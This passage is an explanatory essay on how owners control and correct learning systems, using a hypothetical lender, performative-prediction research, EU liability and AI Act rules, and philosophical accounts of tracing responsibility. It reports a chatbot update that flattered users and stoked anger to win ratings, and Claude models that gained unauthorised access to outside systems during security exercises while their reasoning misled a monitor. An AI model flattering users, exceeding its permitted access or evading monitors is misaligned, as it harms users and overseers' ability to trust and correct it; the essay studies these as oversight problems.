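OpenAI tested the combined update before releasing it. The results of its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but none of the evaluations measured flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the good response from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

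The user trial was a poor check because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had just begun to reward. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering users would do well in both training and the trial. The expert testers' doubts were more informative because they came from a different measure.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Besides flattering people, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Restoring an old version is more dependable than retraining, because the owner already knows how that version behaves. OpenAI had much control over how long the fault lasted, but it did not prevent the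 fault from reaching users of ChatGPT, which had about 500 million a week.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction may be a better measure, but it takes longer to collect, so a fault could go unnoticed for longer. The fuller report announced evaluations for flattery and an optional trial phase for users who want to give feedback before release. It also committed OpenAI to blocking a release over behaviour problems, even when the metrics are good and the only evidence is testers' judgment.

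### Learning only from approved borrowers

Another problem with retraining is that it corrects unjustified approvals much better than unjustified refusals, because the lender's records cover only people it approved. Suppose the lender puts the baker's chance of default at 7.6 per cent and refuses everyone above 6 per cent, but only 3 per cent of people like her would default. It refuses them all, so next year's records include none of them and provide no reason to lower the estimate. If the lender had instead estimated 3 per cent when the true figure was 7.6, it would have approved these people, seen the defaults and raised the estimate.

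*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that retraining a model only on data from approved people can leave it arbitrarily far from the solution that complete data would give. This can happen even if the decisions do not affect anyone's behavior. Employers have the same difficulty. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) simulates a firm that retrains its selection model after every 100 applicants but can add results only for people whom both the model and the human recruiters chose.

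One remedy is to approve some refused applicants at random. Among 240 approved applicants like the baker, the lender should see about 18 defaults if its estimate was right and about 7 if the true rate was 3 per cent. A cheaper method is to infer how refused applicants would have repaid. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, 2024) tested such methods on data from a randomised trial that represented the whole population of borrowers. It found that they had only modest potential to improve credit models, and that correcting the way lenders evaluate their models was much more promising. Random approvals may therefore help the lender more by testing its model fairly than by adding training data.

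### Retraining until nothing changes

A lender's estimates can also change how borrowers behave. If the lender charges more interest to people it considers risky, the higher payments may cause some of them to default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions performative when they influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. They write D(θ) for the data that appear when a model with parameters θ is in use. Retraining means choosing the model with the lowest average loss on D(θ), putting it into use, and repeating this with the new data.

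A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the data that its own use produces, so retraining returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining approaches a single stable model if

εβ / γ < 1.

Here ε limits how far the data move when the parameters change by one unit, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes. The loss must also curve upwards around its minimum, and γ is the least curvature it can have. The ratio is the contraction rate. After t rounds of retraining, the remaining distance to the stable model is at most

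(εβ / γ)ᵗ × the starting distance.

Suppose the lender makes a single estimate for a whole region and sets the interest rate accordingly, so that

default rate = 5 + 0.5 × estimate,

with both in per cent. If the loss is the squared error, β and γ are equal and the contraction rate is 0.5. The stable estimate is 10 per cent, because 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 10. The lender starts with an estimate of 18 per cent, and in each round it adopts the default rate it has just observed.

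| Times retrained | Estimate | Resulting default rate | Distance from stable estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 14% | 8 points |
| 1 | 14% | 12% | 4 points |
| 2 | 12% | 11% | 2 points |
| 3 | 11% | 10.5% | 1 point |

The feedback makes the estimate accurate, but at the stable point, half the defaults happen because of the interest the lender charges based on that estimate. If the lender treated everyone as certain to repay and charged the lowest rate, only 5 per cent would default. Its average squared error would also be lower, at 0.05 instead of 0.09 (counting a default as 1 and repayment as 0). Retraining does not find this better solution, because each round takes the latest data as given.

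Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data it produces. They show that stable and optimal models lie close together when predictions have little influence on the data and the loss function is strongly curved. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that an optimal model is usually much harder to find than a stable one. Stability can be checked using only the data the model produces, but checking optimality requires comparing the model with every other model, each judged on its own data.

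Even an optimal model may not do what its owner wants. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a model predicts the flips of a coin whose bias grows with the prediction. The optimal model makes the coin more biased than the stable model does, because a more biased coin is easier to predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns that retraining may also settle on an unfair model.

A medical example shows how much harm a stable model can do. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give fewer cancer patients radiotherapy. It treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. If there are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy makes no difference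 to those with slow-growing tumours, the hospital treats the 100 patients who don't benefit and leaves untreated the 100 whose tumours would respond.

| | Survivors, slow-growing tumours | Survivors, fast-growing tumours | Model's ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital treats everyone | 70 | 50 | 0.60 |
| Hospital follows the model | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |

The ranking score is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. This score improves even though 20 more people die. Retraining would only lower the forecast for fast-growing tumours from 50 to 30 per cent, and the hospital would go on withholding the treatment. The hospital would discover the harm by comparing how many patients survived before and after it adopted the model or, better still, by running a trial.

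### When retraining does not settle

Sometimes no stable model exists. Suppose the lender sends a debt adviser to borrowers whenever it estimates that 10 per cent or more will default, and that advisers reduce the default rate from 14 per cent to 6 per cent. If the lender estimates 14 per cent, it sends advisers and 6 per cent default. It then retrains, lowers its estimate to 6 per cent and stops sending advisers, so the default rate returns to 14 per cent. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that sudden changes of this kind are common in practice, because people often act only when a prediction crosses a threshold.

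Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, get round this by choosing at random among several models. The lender could use one model that estimates just over 10 per cent and another that estimates just under. If it tossed a coin for each borrower to choose between them, half would get an adviser and 10 per cent would default overall. Retraining on the combined results would then change almost nothing. They prove that such mixtures always exist for a broad class of losses, however predictions affect the data. The number of models their method must deploy grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so it suits small models better than large networks. The mixture is also poor for borrowers, because half of them go without an adviser when sending one to everybody would reduce defaults to 6 per cent.

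Strong effects can make a stable model hard to find even without a threshold. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that once the contraction rate exceeds 1 by more than a tiny margin, finding a stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Nobody knows a fast general method for finding a Nash equilibrium.

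Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, offers a more hopeful result for cases in which part of the outcome does not depend on the model. Suppose a video site displays a video more prominently when it predicts that people will watch it for longer. Retraining follows the rule

next prediction = (s + b × current prediction) / (1 + δ),

where s is the watch time due to the video's quality, b is the strength of the site's influence and δ is a penalty on large predictions. With b = 1.5 and no penalty, the predictions grow without limit. With δ = 1, they settle at s / (1 + δ − b), or 2s. A video with 2 minutes of watch time due to quality gets a prediction of 4, and one with 1 minute gets 2. The site ranks them correctly, although people watch the better one for 2 + 1.5 × 4 = 8 minutes, twice the prediction.

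This could be enough for an owner who only needs a ranking, but not for a lender that applies a cut-off. The ranking can also be wrong if the influence differs between videos. If b were 1.9 for the worse video, its prediction would settle at 1 / 0.1 = 10 and it would rank first. The penalty makes retraining settle, but the owner still has to check whether the result is the one it wanted.

### A test environment that was not isolated

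Owners often test a system for faults before release, and the results can mislead them if the test environment is not what they think it is. In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. A configuration error had connected the exercises to the internet, although the models had been told they had no internet access and Anthropic believed this too.

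One incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first search had missed some of the records. Tests before release had not predicted such behaviour, and none had given a model a task with no permitted solution in a setting that showed signs of being both simulated and real. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but it also faults the models for acting recklessly and discounting evidence that their surroundings were real.

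A model's reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind and found that they would have missed the most serious incident because the reasoning described the environment as simulated. An owner therefore needs some checks that don't depend on what the system reports, such as trying to reach the internet from the test machines.

It is also hard to tell whether a correction has worked. When Anthropic recreated the most serious incident in a simulation, two newer models took severely harmful actions in roughly 30 per cent of trials, compared with 80 per cent for the model originally involved. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the improvement implies for real situations.

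### Specifying, running, inspecting and revising

Agents that take many small steps are difficult to correct one decision at a time. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the leader of a research group. Approving each one would defeat the purpose of having the agent. Each time it declines a meeting, the refusal may be reasonable, because the slot is taken or the request came late. Yet over a week most of the refusals may fall on students, whom the leader has a duty to supervise.

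Baum and colleagues propose anticipatory oversight, which builds on the idea of meaningful human control. Before the agent starts, the leader writes a "normative agenda" that sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the considerations it should weigh, and when it must hand a matter back. The agent then works within the agenda, and the leader inspects the agent's record for patterns and revises the agenda. After seeing the refusals, for example, she might give students' requests priority. Anticipatory oversight supplements intervention while the agent is running, since the leader also specifies in the agenda when a person should step in.

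In this feedback loop, the leader also learns what to measure. She may not have thought to protect supervision until the agent neglected it. The loop works only if her revisions take effect in time. If she inspects the agent every week but each change requires a month of retraining, the next three inspections will cover behaviour from before the change. She can shorten the delay by changing the agent's instructions or limiting its access instead of retraining it, but she must then check that it complies.

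Some tools speed up correction during training. *Interactive Training 2* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets a person or an automated controller adjust a run in progress. A researcher who sees a problem with the loss can ask for a smaller step size, an extra test or a saved copy of the model. The training program applies each request at a safe point, and a journal records who made it and whether it succeeded. In one demonstration, accuracy on the hardest arithmetic puzzles rose from 3 to 23 per cent over eight training runs, the first of which did not use the controller. Zhang and colleagues do not present this as a controlled comparison, and they warn that limiting what a controller may change cannot guarantee that its decisions are safe. Faster adjustment would have helped OpenAI in April 2025 only if someone had also been measuring flattery.

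Records such as journals and agendas can also make an owner look more in control than it is. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that, under their own proposal, an organisation could write an agenda, hold regular inspections and file the results without changing anything the agent does. They reply that three features of the proposal help people recognise such a pretence: the agenda has to give reasons and not just rules, inspectors have to check the agent's conduct over time against those reasons, and the person in charge remains answerable for harm even if the paperwork is in order.

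Baum and colleagues accept that none of this prevents the illusion. The reply also works only if someone outside the organisation, or at least independent of the people who run the agent, can see the records. On their account, changing the agenda should change the agent's behaviour, which suggests a more direct test. The research leader could change one instruction, such as how to treat late requests from students, and count how many meetings the agent declines before and after. If the number stays the same, the agenda does not give her control over that part of the agent's work.

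## Who in the chain of owners, staff and suppliers holds the control

The leader of a research group can write her agent's instructions, read its records and change the instructions herself. At the lender, different people do these jobs, and some of them work for other companies. The lender's board has authority over the whole project, but its members may never have opened a training file.

### The people behind one refusal

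Suppose the lender buys a general language model, the base model, from a supplier. The lender fine-tunes it on records from a data vendor and on its own officers' decisions, pays raters to score its answers, and later retrains it on users' feedback. The system then refuses the baker a loan.

| Contributor | Can set | Knows | Can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Budget, aims, acceptable risk | Summaries from managers | The whole project, by ending it |
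| Managers | Pass marks, cut-off, release date | Test results | A release or a cut-off |
| Engineers | Training records, objective, step size | How the system learned and where it fails | A training run, with permission |
| Data vendor | Which records it sells | Where the records came from | Its own errors, in later deliveries |
| Maker of the base model | The first round of training | How the base model learned, but little about borrowers | Later versions of the base model |
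| Paid raters | Scores for single answers | The answers in front of them | Very little |
| Users | Their own ratings and complaints | How the system treated them | Very little |

Nobody in the table has everything needed to control the refusal. The board can end the project, but it would not know which records to change so that the baker gets a loan. An engineer might know, but needs a manager's permission to release a new version.

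Raters and users have even less control, though their influence can be large. If 50 raters share the scoring equally, a careless one spoils 2 per cent of the scores, while a mistake in the written guide they all follow can spoil every score. ChatGPT's users helped make it flattering by giving good ratings to answers they liked, but none of them directed how it changed.

The supplier that made the base model determined most of what the model can do, but it had no plan about bakers, and Shepherd's account of control requires a plan. If the lender uses the model through the supplier's online service, however, the supplier can replace it, and the lender will then have tested a model that is no longer in use. A lender with its own copy can keep the version it tested.

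The supplier also has owners, and not all of them have authority over training. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's share prospectus that its founders will largely run it through a special class of share. An investor who buys ordinary shares owns part of Anthropic but does not own its models in the sense used here.

### Working through people who can refuse

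When the board tells its staff to reduce unequal treatment, it adds a layer of indirect control. The board instructs the engineers, who adjust the training, which changes the parameters. Each extra step can fail. If an instruction passes through three people and each has a 90 per cent chance of passing it on correctly, it arrives intact about 73 per cent of the time (0.9³).

But people can also repair an instruction. An engineer who finds an order unclear can ask what the board wants. If such questions correct half the misunderstandings at each step, the instruction survives all three steps intact 0.95³, or about 86 per cent, of the time. A training program will minimise the objective as written, even if it contains a typing error. Staff who understand the purpose of an order can also apply it to cases the board never considered, such as a town where a factory has closed.

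Staff can refuse too. If the board ordered them to exclude that town, some engineers might resign or report the order to a regulator. That would make applicants safer and give the board less control over whom the lender excludes. The engineers decide whether to cooperate, much as Peacocke's neurophysiologist decided how the man moved. But the board can ask for their reasons, respond to those reasons or hire someone else, so a refusal need not end its control. How much control it keeps depends on how many people would carry out the order once they understood it.

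### Control that no member has

Suppose the lender's board has five members and decides by majority whether to release the system. One member has decided how to vote, and each of the other four is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the rest. If she votes for release, the system goes out if at least two of the others do the same, which happens in 11 cases out of 16, or about 69 per cent. If she votes against, it still goes out in 5 cases out of 16, or about 31 per cent. Her vote makes a difference, but she cannot reliably get either result. The five together can release the system or hold it back whenever they agree to.

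A group can therefore have control that none of its members has. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes the group an agent. Llorca Albareda (2024), in *Uncovering the Gap*, argues that the supposed responsibility gaps around AI either are cases of the problem of many hands or require us to accept that collectives can be responsible agents. In the problem of many hands, many people each contribute to an outcome and no single contribution seems enough.

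Applying Shepherd's measure to an organisation raises a similar question, because Shepherd defines plans as mental states. The measure applies easily to five board members who share a plan. It is less clear whether it applies to a lender that follows a written policy whose author has retired and which no employee knows in full. If the policy still guides staff, and they adjust their work when it is failing, it seems reasonable to count the policy as the lender's plan. Anyone who thinks a plan must be in someone's mind would have to say that the lender's results are reliable but that nobody controls them.

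Even with the right people, this kind of control fails if those who know about a fault do not tell those who can act on it, as happened with the lender's analyst. The lender could check for this with a drill in which it puts a known fault into a test copy of the system, tells only the person running the drill, and measures how long staff take to withdraw the copy. If staff usually find the fault but nobody acts on it, the lender should change who reports to whom before it hires more analysts.

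### When AI systems do the work

AI systems now do much of the engineers' work at leading laboratories. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), citing the company's amended prospectus, puts the share at over 90 per cent by September. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that AI generated 75 per cent of Google's new code in April, up from 50 per cent the previous autumn, and that engineers then approve this code.

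These percentages are a poor measure of who is in control. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that the share depends on what is counted, for example whether it includes short scripts that someone runs once. An engineer who specifies and checks every change controls the code even if an AI writes it, so how much of the code people can check is a better measure of control.

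Europa Press reports that Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If checking one engineer's daily output used to take half an hour, and the time grows in proportion to the amount of code, it would now take over 22 hours. A company in this position has to check less carefully, produce less or let a machine do the checking.

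Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change. The company found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is useful because human engineers had missed all of those bugs, but a reviewer of the same kind as the writer may miss the same faults. Suppose 1,000 changes each contain a fault and the reviewer catches 90 per cent of them, leaving 100. If neither the writer nor the reviewer can recognise half of the faults, the reviewer catches 90 per cent of the other 500 and leaves 550 in total.

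The evidence that models produce training data and evaluate results consists of examples, and does not show what share of this work they do overall. Models drafted and rewrote the training answers in Kutasov's experiments on ethical advice. Anthropic uses Claude to judge whether its engineers' sessions with Claude succeeded, so the reported 76 per cent success rate on the most open-ended tasks is based on a model's judgments.

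In April 2026, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best, while two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

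The researchers were in the lender's position. They set an objective and models found a way to score well on it, but the success did not fully generalise. An owner can keep this kind of control without doing any of the work, provided that the score measures what the owner wants and someone checks the result in the intended setting. The owner loses control if the same models also choose the problems, write the scoring rules and judge the results, because a shared fault would then pass every check.

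Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the data it uses to measure its pace of development arrive late, so it might not notice a sharp acceleration until after it has happened. The company also says it does not expect to be able to safely let Claude build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding. A lender that buys a base model relies on its supplier's knowledge of that model, and the supplier may increasingly rely on reports from other models.

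### Manufacturers' control in European law

European law uses the word "control" to help decide who must compensate an injured person. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), treats software as a product. Its recitals say that the developer of an AI system should count as a manufacturer, as DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes. Anyone who develops a product for their own use also counts as a manufacturer, which would include the lender.

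The directive's definition of "manufacturer's control" has two parts:

- the manufacturer integrates, connects or supplies a component, including a software update, or modifies the product, or it authorises or consents to a third party doing so;
- the manufacturer has the ability to supply software updates or upgrades, itself or through a third party.

On the natural reading, a manufacturer has control of a product if it can send updates to it. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It cannot use that defence if the defect is due to software within its control, to an update, or to the lack of an update needed for safety. Courts must also consider how the ability to keep learning affects a product and, if the manufacturer kept control after the sale, when that control ended.

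Matthias's elevator company could therefore no longer defend itself just by saying that the elevator changed its own parameters after delivery. If the company could still send updates and the elevator learned to do something that injured a passenger, the company would probably be liable. It might avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defence. The directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it would not compensate the executive who missed a meeting or the baker who was refused a loan.

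The new rules apply to products that go on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive continues to cover earlier products.

A company can have control in this legal sense and still have little power to steer the system. A manufacturer may be able to send an update but not know how to train one that removes the fault. If two companies are liable for the same damage, an injured person can claim the full amount from either, however little that company could have done to prevent it. These rules make it easier for victims to get compensation and encourage companies to maintain their products. A judgment against a company is therefore weak evidence that it could have changed the outcome.

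### Changing someone else's model

The EU's AI Act places separate duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, such as documenting how it was trained and publishing a summary of the training content. The Act does not say when a company that modifies such a model becomes a provider itself. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), in the text PPC Land (2025) reproduces, say this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning its potential for large-scale harm.

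As an indication that a modifier has become a provider, the Commission looks at whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original amount, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, few companies are expected to become providers this way, and the guidelines are not legally binding. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

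The lender would be far below the threshold. Suppose its supplier trained the base model on 10 trillion tokens, and the lender fine-tunes all the parameters on 5,000 applications of 1,000 tokens each, going through them three times. That is 15 million tokens. The computing power needed to train a model of a given size is roughly proportional to the amount of data, so the lender would need about 3.3 trillion tokens, over 200,000 times as many, to reach one third of the computing power its supplier used.

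Yet the dataset of ethical advice in Kutasov's experiments was smaller still, and it prevented nearly all of the misconduct. Computing power is therefore a bad guide to who controls a model's behaviour, though it may be a workable guide to who should write the documentation. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides duties between model makers, fine-tuners, integrators and users based on principles that include control and foreseeability. On those principles, a company that fine-tunes a model for lending should answer for the effects on lending that it intended or could have predicted, however little computing power it used.

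According to a footnote in the guidelines, if a customer fine-tunes a model through the supplier's online service, control over the model's weights may help decide which of them counts as the modifier. A lender that only uploads its data to such a service chooses what the model learns from, but the supplier holds the fine-tuned weights.

The lender may also have duties as the provider of the lending system it builds on the model. The AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Mayer Brown reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, and that some of a provider's duties can pass to a company that only uses a system.

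A high-risk system normally needs a new assessment after a substantial change. Recital 128 of the Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning, if the provider determined the changes in advance and the original assessment covered them. A lender could hardly predict each new parameter value, but it could set limits, such as blocking any update that fails the postcode test.

### Giving other people a say

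The baker has more at stake in the refusal than most of the people who contributed to it. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, propose that everyone a system affects should have a say in how companies develop it. They draw on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, and write an AI system as

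f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y,

where X is the input, Pᵢ is what stakeholder i says they want, and Y is the output. For the lender, X might be an application, and the stakeholders might include borrowers' groups and a tenants' association. For any one application, the system then works like an election in which the stakeholders are the voters and the possible outputs are the candidates.

This allows Bachmann and colleagues to judge AI systems by standards developed for voting rules. One is participation, which requires that nobody does worse by stating their preferences:

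f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) ⪰ᵢ f(X, P₁, …, Pᵢ₋₁, Pᵢ₊₁, …, Pₙ),

where ⪰ᵢ means "is at least as good for stakeholder i as". The lender could test this by running 1,000 applications with and without the tenants' association's preferences, and counting how often the association prefers the result without them. It would have to repeat the runs if the outputs vary by chance.

A system can pass such tests without giving stakeholders control. One that ignores everybody never makes anyone worse off for taking part, and it satisfies anonymity, the requirement to treat all voters alike. Pareto efficiency rules out an output if another would be better for someone and worse for nobody, but a system that always obeyed one stakeholder could satisfy it. The lender would also need to check how often the output changes in the direction each group asked for.

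Bachmann and colleagues also identify development decisions that stakeholders could share, from whether to build the system at all to the choice of data, labels, objectives and release standards. They suggest a different voting method for each kind of decision. For numerical standards they recommend methods based on the median, which limit the effect of extreme demands. Suppose five groups vote on how often changing the postcode may alter a decision, and propose limits of 0.5, 1, 1, 2 and 5 per cent. The median is 1 per cent and the average is 1.9 per cent. If the last group raises its demand to 20 per cent to increase the final limit, the average rises to 4.9 per cent but the median stays at 1 per cent.

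The proposal has not yet been tested in practice. Bachmann and colleagues leave open who the stakeholders are and how much weight each should have, and they acknowledge that developers could use technical requirements as an excuse to ignore the public. They also don't count the company that runs the system as a stakeholder, because it ultimately decides what f is. Unless a law or contract binds the company to the result, it can drop the stakeholders' preferences whenever it likes, so the stakeholders have at most influence over the system.

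Even a binding vote would decide only the lender's target. The five groups chose the same limit the lender had set for itself, and more than half of the systems the lender trained with the fairness penalty failed to meet that limit in the new region.

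## Responsibility for outcomes traced back to earlier choices

When the lender's system refuses the baker, nobody at the lender is making a decision about her. People often excuse themselves by saying they had no control over what happened, but this fails if they lost control through their own earlier choice. *The Truth about Tracing* (Fischer and Tognazzini, 2009) describes Dan, who gets drunk at a party, drives home and runs over a pedestrian. By then his reflexes are too slow to avoid the accident. He is still responsible, because he had control when he chose to drink. Philosophers call this tracing his responsibility back to the earlier choice.

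Fischer and Ravizza have a particular need for tracing. On their theory, responsibility requires guidance control, and a very drunk driver may be unable to respond to reasons at all. As *Resisting Tracing's Siren Song* (2016) explains, many defenders of such theories therefore add a tracing condition. It has three parts:

- the person had control over what they did at the earlier time;
- what they did then caused the later outcome in a suitable way;
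- they could reasonably have foreseen the outcome at that time.

If someone had forced Dan to drink, he would lack the required earlier control. If his brakes had failed and a sober driver would have hit the same pedestrian, his drinking would not have caused the accident. Shabo (2014), in *More Trouble with Tracing*, gives an example of missing foresight in which someone secretly spikes a driver's iced tea and the driver could not have known that drinking it was dangerous.

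Responsibility can also be traced back to an earlier omission. The philosopher Angela Smith describes forgetting a close friend's birthday, which she never chose to do. Fischer and Tognazzini trace her responsibility to steps she failed to take, such as writing the date in a calendar. If she had taken every reasonable step and still forgotten, they would not hold her responsible.

Tracing requires less control than an owner would need to get the decisions it wants. Suppose one drunken journey in 1,000 ends in a crash. Dan could not reliably cause a crash by drinking, so he has only influence over whether one happens. But he could reliably have avoided a drunken crash by taking a taxi, and that is enough for tracing. The lender's penalty for unequal treatment produced a fair system for the new region in only 9 runs out of 20, but the lender could always have sent that region's applications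 to its loan officers. An owner therefore cannot escape responsibility just by showing that its training methods are unreliable.

### A character formed at fifteen

In *The Trouble with Tracing*, Vargas (2005) argues that many people who seem responsible for an outcome could not have foreseen it at any suitable earlier time. In the best-known example, Jeff is a middle manager who lays off long-serving employees in a rude and insensitive way. At fifteen, he decided that girls preferred boys who behaved like jerks and set out to become one. His parents ignored his rudeness, he became popular with girls, and within a school year he was a thorough jerk.

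Vargas supposes that the adult Jeff is too insensitive to control how he treats the employees he lays off, so his responsibility has to come from the decision he made as a teenager. But at fifteen, Jeff could not have foreseen that he would one day lay people off. Vargas concludes that we must give up tracing, refine the foresight requirement, or accept that people are responsible less often than we think.

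Fischer and Tognazzini doubt that Jeff lacks control, since most jerks could behave better if they tried. But even if he does lack it, they think that what he had to foresee depends on how we describe the outcome. They offer three descriptions, from the most specific to the most general:

1. Jeff fires these employees of this company on this day and in this manner.
2. Jeff fires some employees somewhere in a despicable way because of his jerky character.
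3. Jeff treats some people badly because of his jerky character.

At fifteen, Jeff could have foreseen only the most general outcome, but Fischer and Tognazzini think that is enough for responsibility. People who get drunk do not know whom they will hit either. Vargas also considers a version in which Jeff thinks he is becoming cool. Fischer and Tognazzini reply that he should still have expected the behaviour he was copying to hurt people.

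If outcomes can be described as generally as we like, this reply makes almost everything foreseeable. New parents can foresee that their child will one day hurt someone, and any lender can foresee that its system will make mistakes. A reasonable limit is that the description must give the person a reason to choose differently or take a precaution. "I will treat people badly" is a reason not to become a jerk. "The system will make mistakes" gives the lender no reason to change its plans, because loan officers make mistakes too. "The system may refuse reliable people from a town where many others defaulted" is a reason to run the postcode test.

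Shabo describes someone who could not have foreseen even the general outcome. Greg changes schools in seventh grade and copies his scornful, popular classmates without deciding to. He outgrows the rudeness but, without noticing, becomes unable to care about people he regards as his inferiors. Years later, hoping for a slightly larger bonus, he draws up a list of job cuts that includes six that even his superiors question. Shabo goes through twelve points in Greg's life and finds none at which Greg should have seen that he risked causing such harm.

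The six lost jobs still seem to be Greg's fault, because he kept ignoring signs that he was treating people unkindly. Shabo therefore suggests requiring foresight only when an outcome depends on a pivotal moment, such as the decision to drink. If a fault builds up over years, it may be enough for responsibility that the person kept ignoring the warnings.

A lender's system could go wrong in the same way if the lender retrains it every year. Suppose complaints from one town rise slightly after each retraining, and the lender's staff dismiss them every time. The staff may not have been able to foresee the outcome at any single retraining, but on Shabo's proposal the lender could still be to blame for the eventual pattern of refusals. This would not apply to a lender that received no complaints or other warnings.

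Some philosophers think we don't need tracing at all. *In Defense of Tracing* (Flummer 2016) discusses Matt King's argument that recklessness or negligence fully explains why people like Dan are responsible. Andrew Khoury denies that people are to blame for the consequences of what they do, so he holds that a drunk driver who kills someone is no more to blame than an equally drunk one who gets home safely. This view would not help a careless owner much, because a lender that skipped its tests would be just as much to blame even if the baker had never applied.

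### Operators, enablers and control gaps

Dan did both the drinking and the driving, whereas the lender trains a system and the system refuses the baker. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) argue that we can trace blame from one agent to another. For example, someone who sabotages a car may be to blame when its owner crashes. They distinguish operators, who contribute directly to the decisions of a machine or organisation, from enablers, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators, who make those decisions possible. At the lender, an officer who reviews the system's refusals is an operator, while the engineers who trained the system and the managers who released it are enablers.

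In one of their examples, an industrial plant's safety officers and managers fail to put crucial safety measures in place, and a machine breaks down and injures a worker. The machine's operators have an excuse, because these measures were not their job. The safety officers and managers are indirectly to blame. A fully self-driving car has no operators, but its engineers may be to blame in the same way if they were negligent.

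Veluwenkamp and Hindriks conclude that responsibility gaps do not exist. They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for what an artificial agent did, but it is impossible to blame any human for it. They argue that this is contradictory:

1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
2. There can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it.
3. Therefore, if blame is fitting, it is possible to blame someone.

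In their view, an apparent gap is either an accident that is nobody's fault or a case where people have overlooked an enabler. They also warn against assuming that a machine's action deserves as much blame as the same action by a human adult. A machine that cannot respond to moral reasons is more like a young child, and nobody thinks something is missing when a young child is not blamed.

They think the real problem is a control gap, which exists when an agent's actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. Moral control is their term for the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. In practice, a machine has a control gap if it exposes people to an unacceptable risk. Its enablers then have a duty to close the gap, for example by letting people intervene, adding safety barriers or restricting where the machine operates. The enablers can be to blame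 for leaving a gap open even if nobody has been harmed yet.

The elevator company is an enabler. It could have prevented the executive's long wait by choosing a different objective, so it may be to blame for the wait even though it could not have predicted it. This answers much of Matthias's argument that makers are not responsible for what their learning machines do.

The argument that gaps are contradictory is less effective, because Matthias does not have to claim that blame is fitting. He could simply be worried that learning machines will often harm people without anyone being to blame. Calling these cases accidents does not make them less worrying. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's duty to close control gaps offers a better reply. If such accidents are frequent or serious, the machine may be too risky to use, and the enablers are then to blame for using it anyway.

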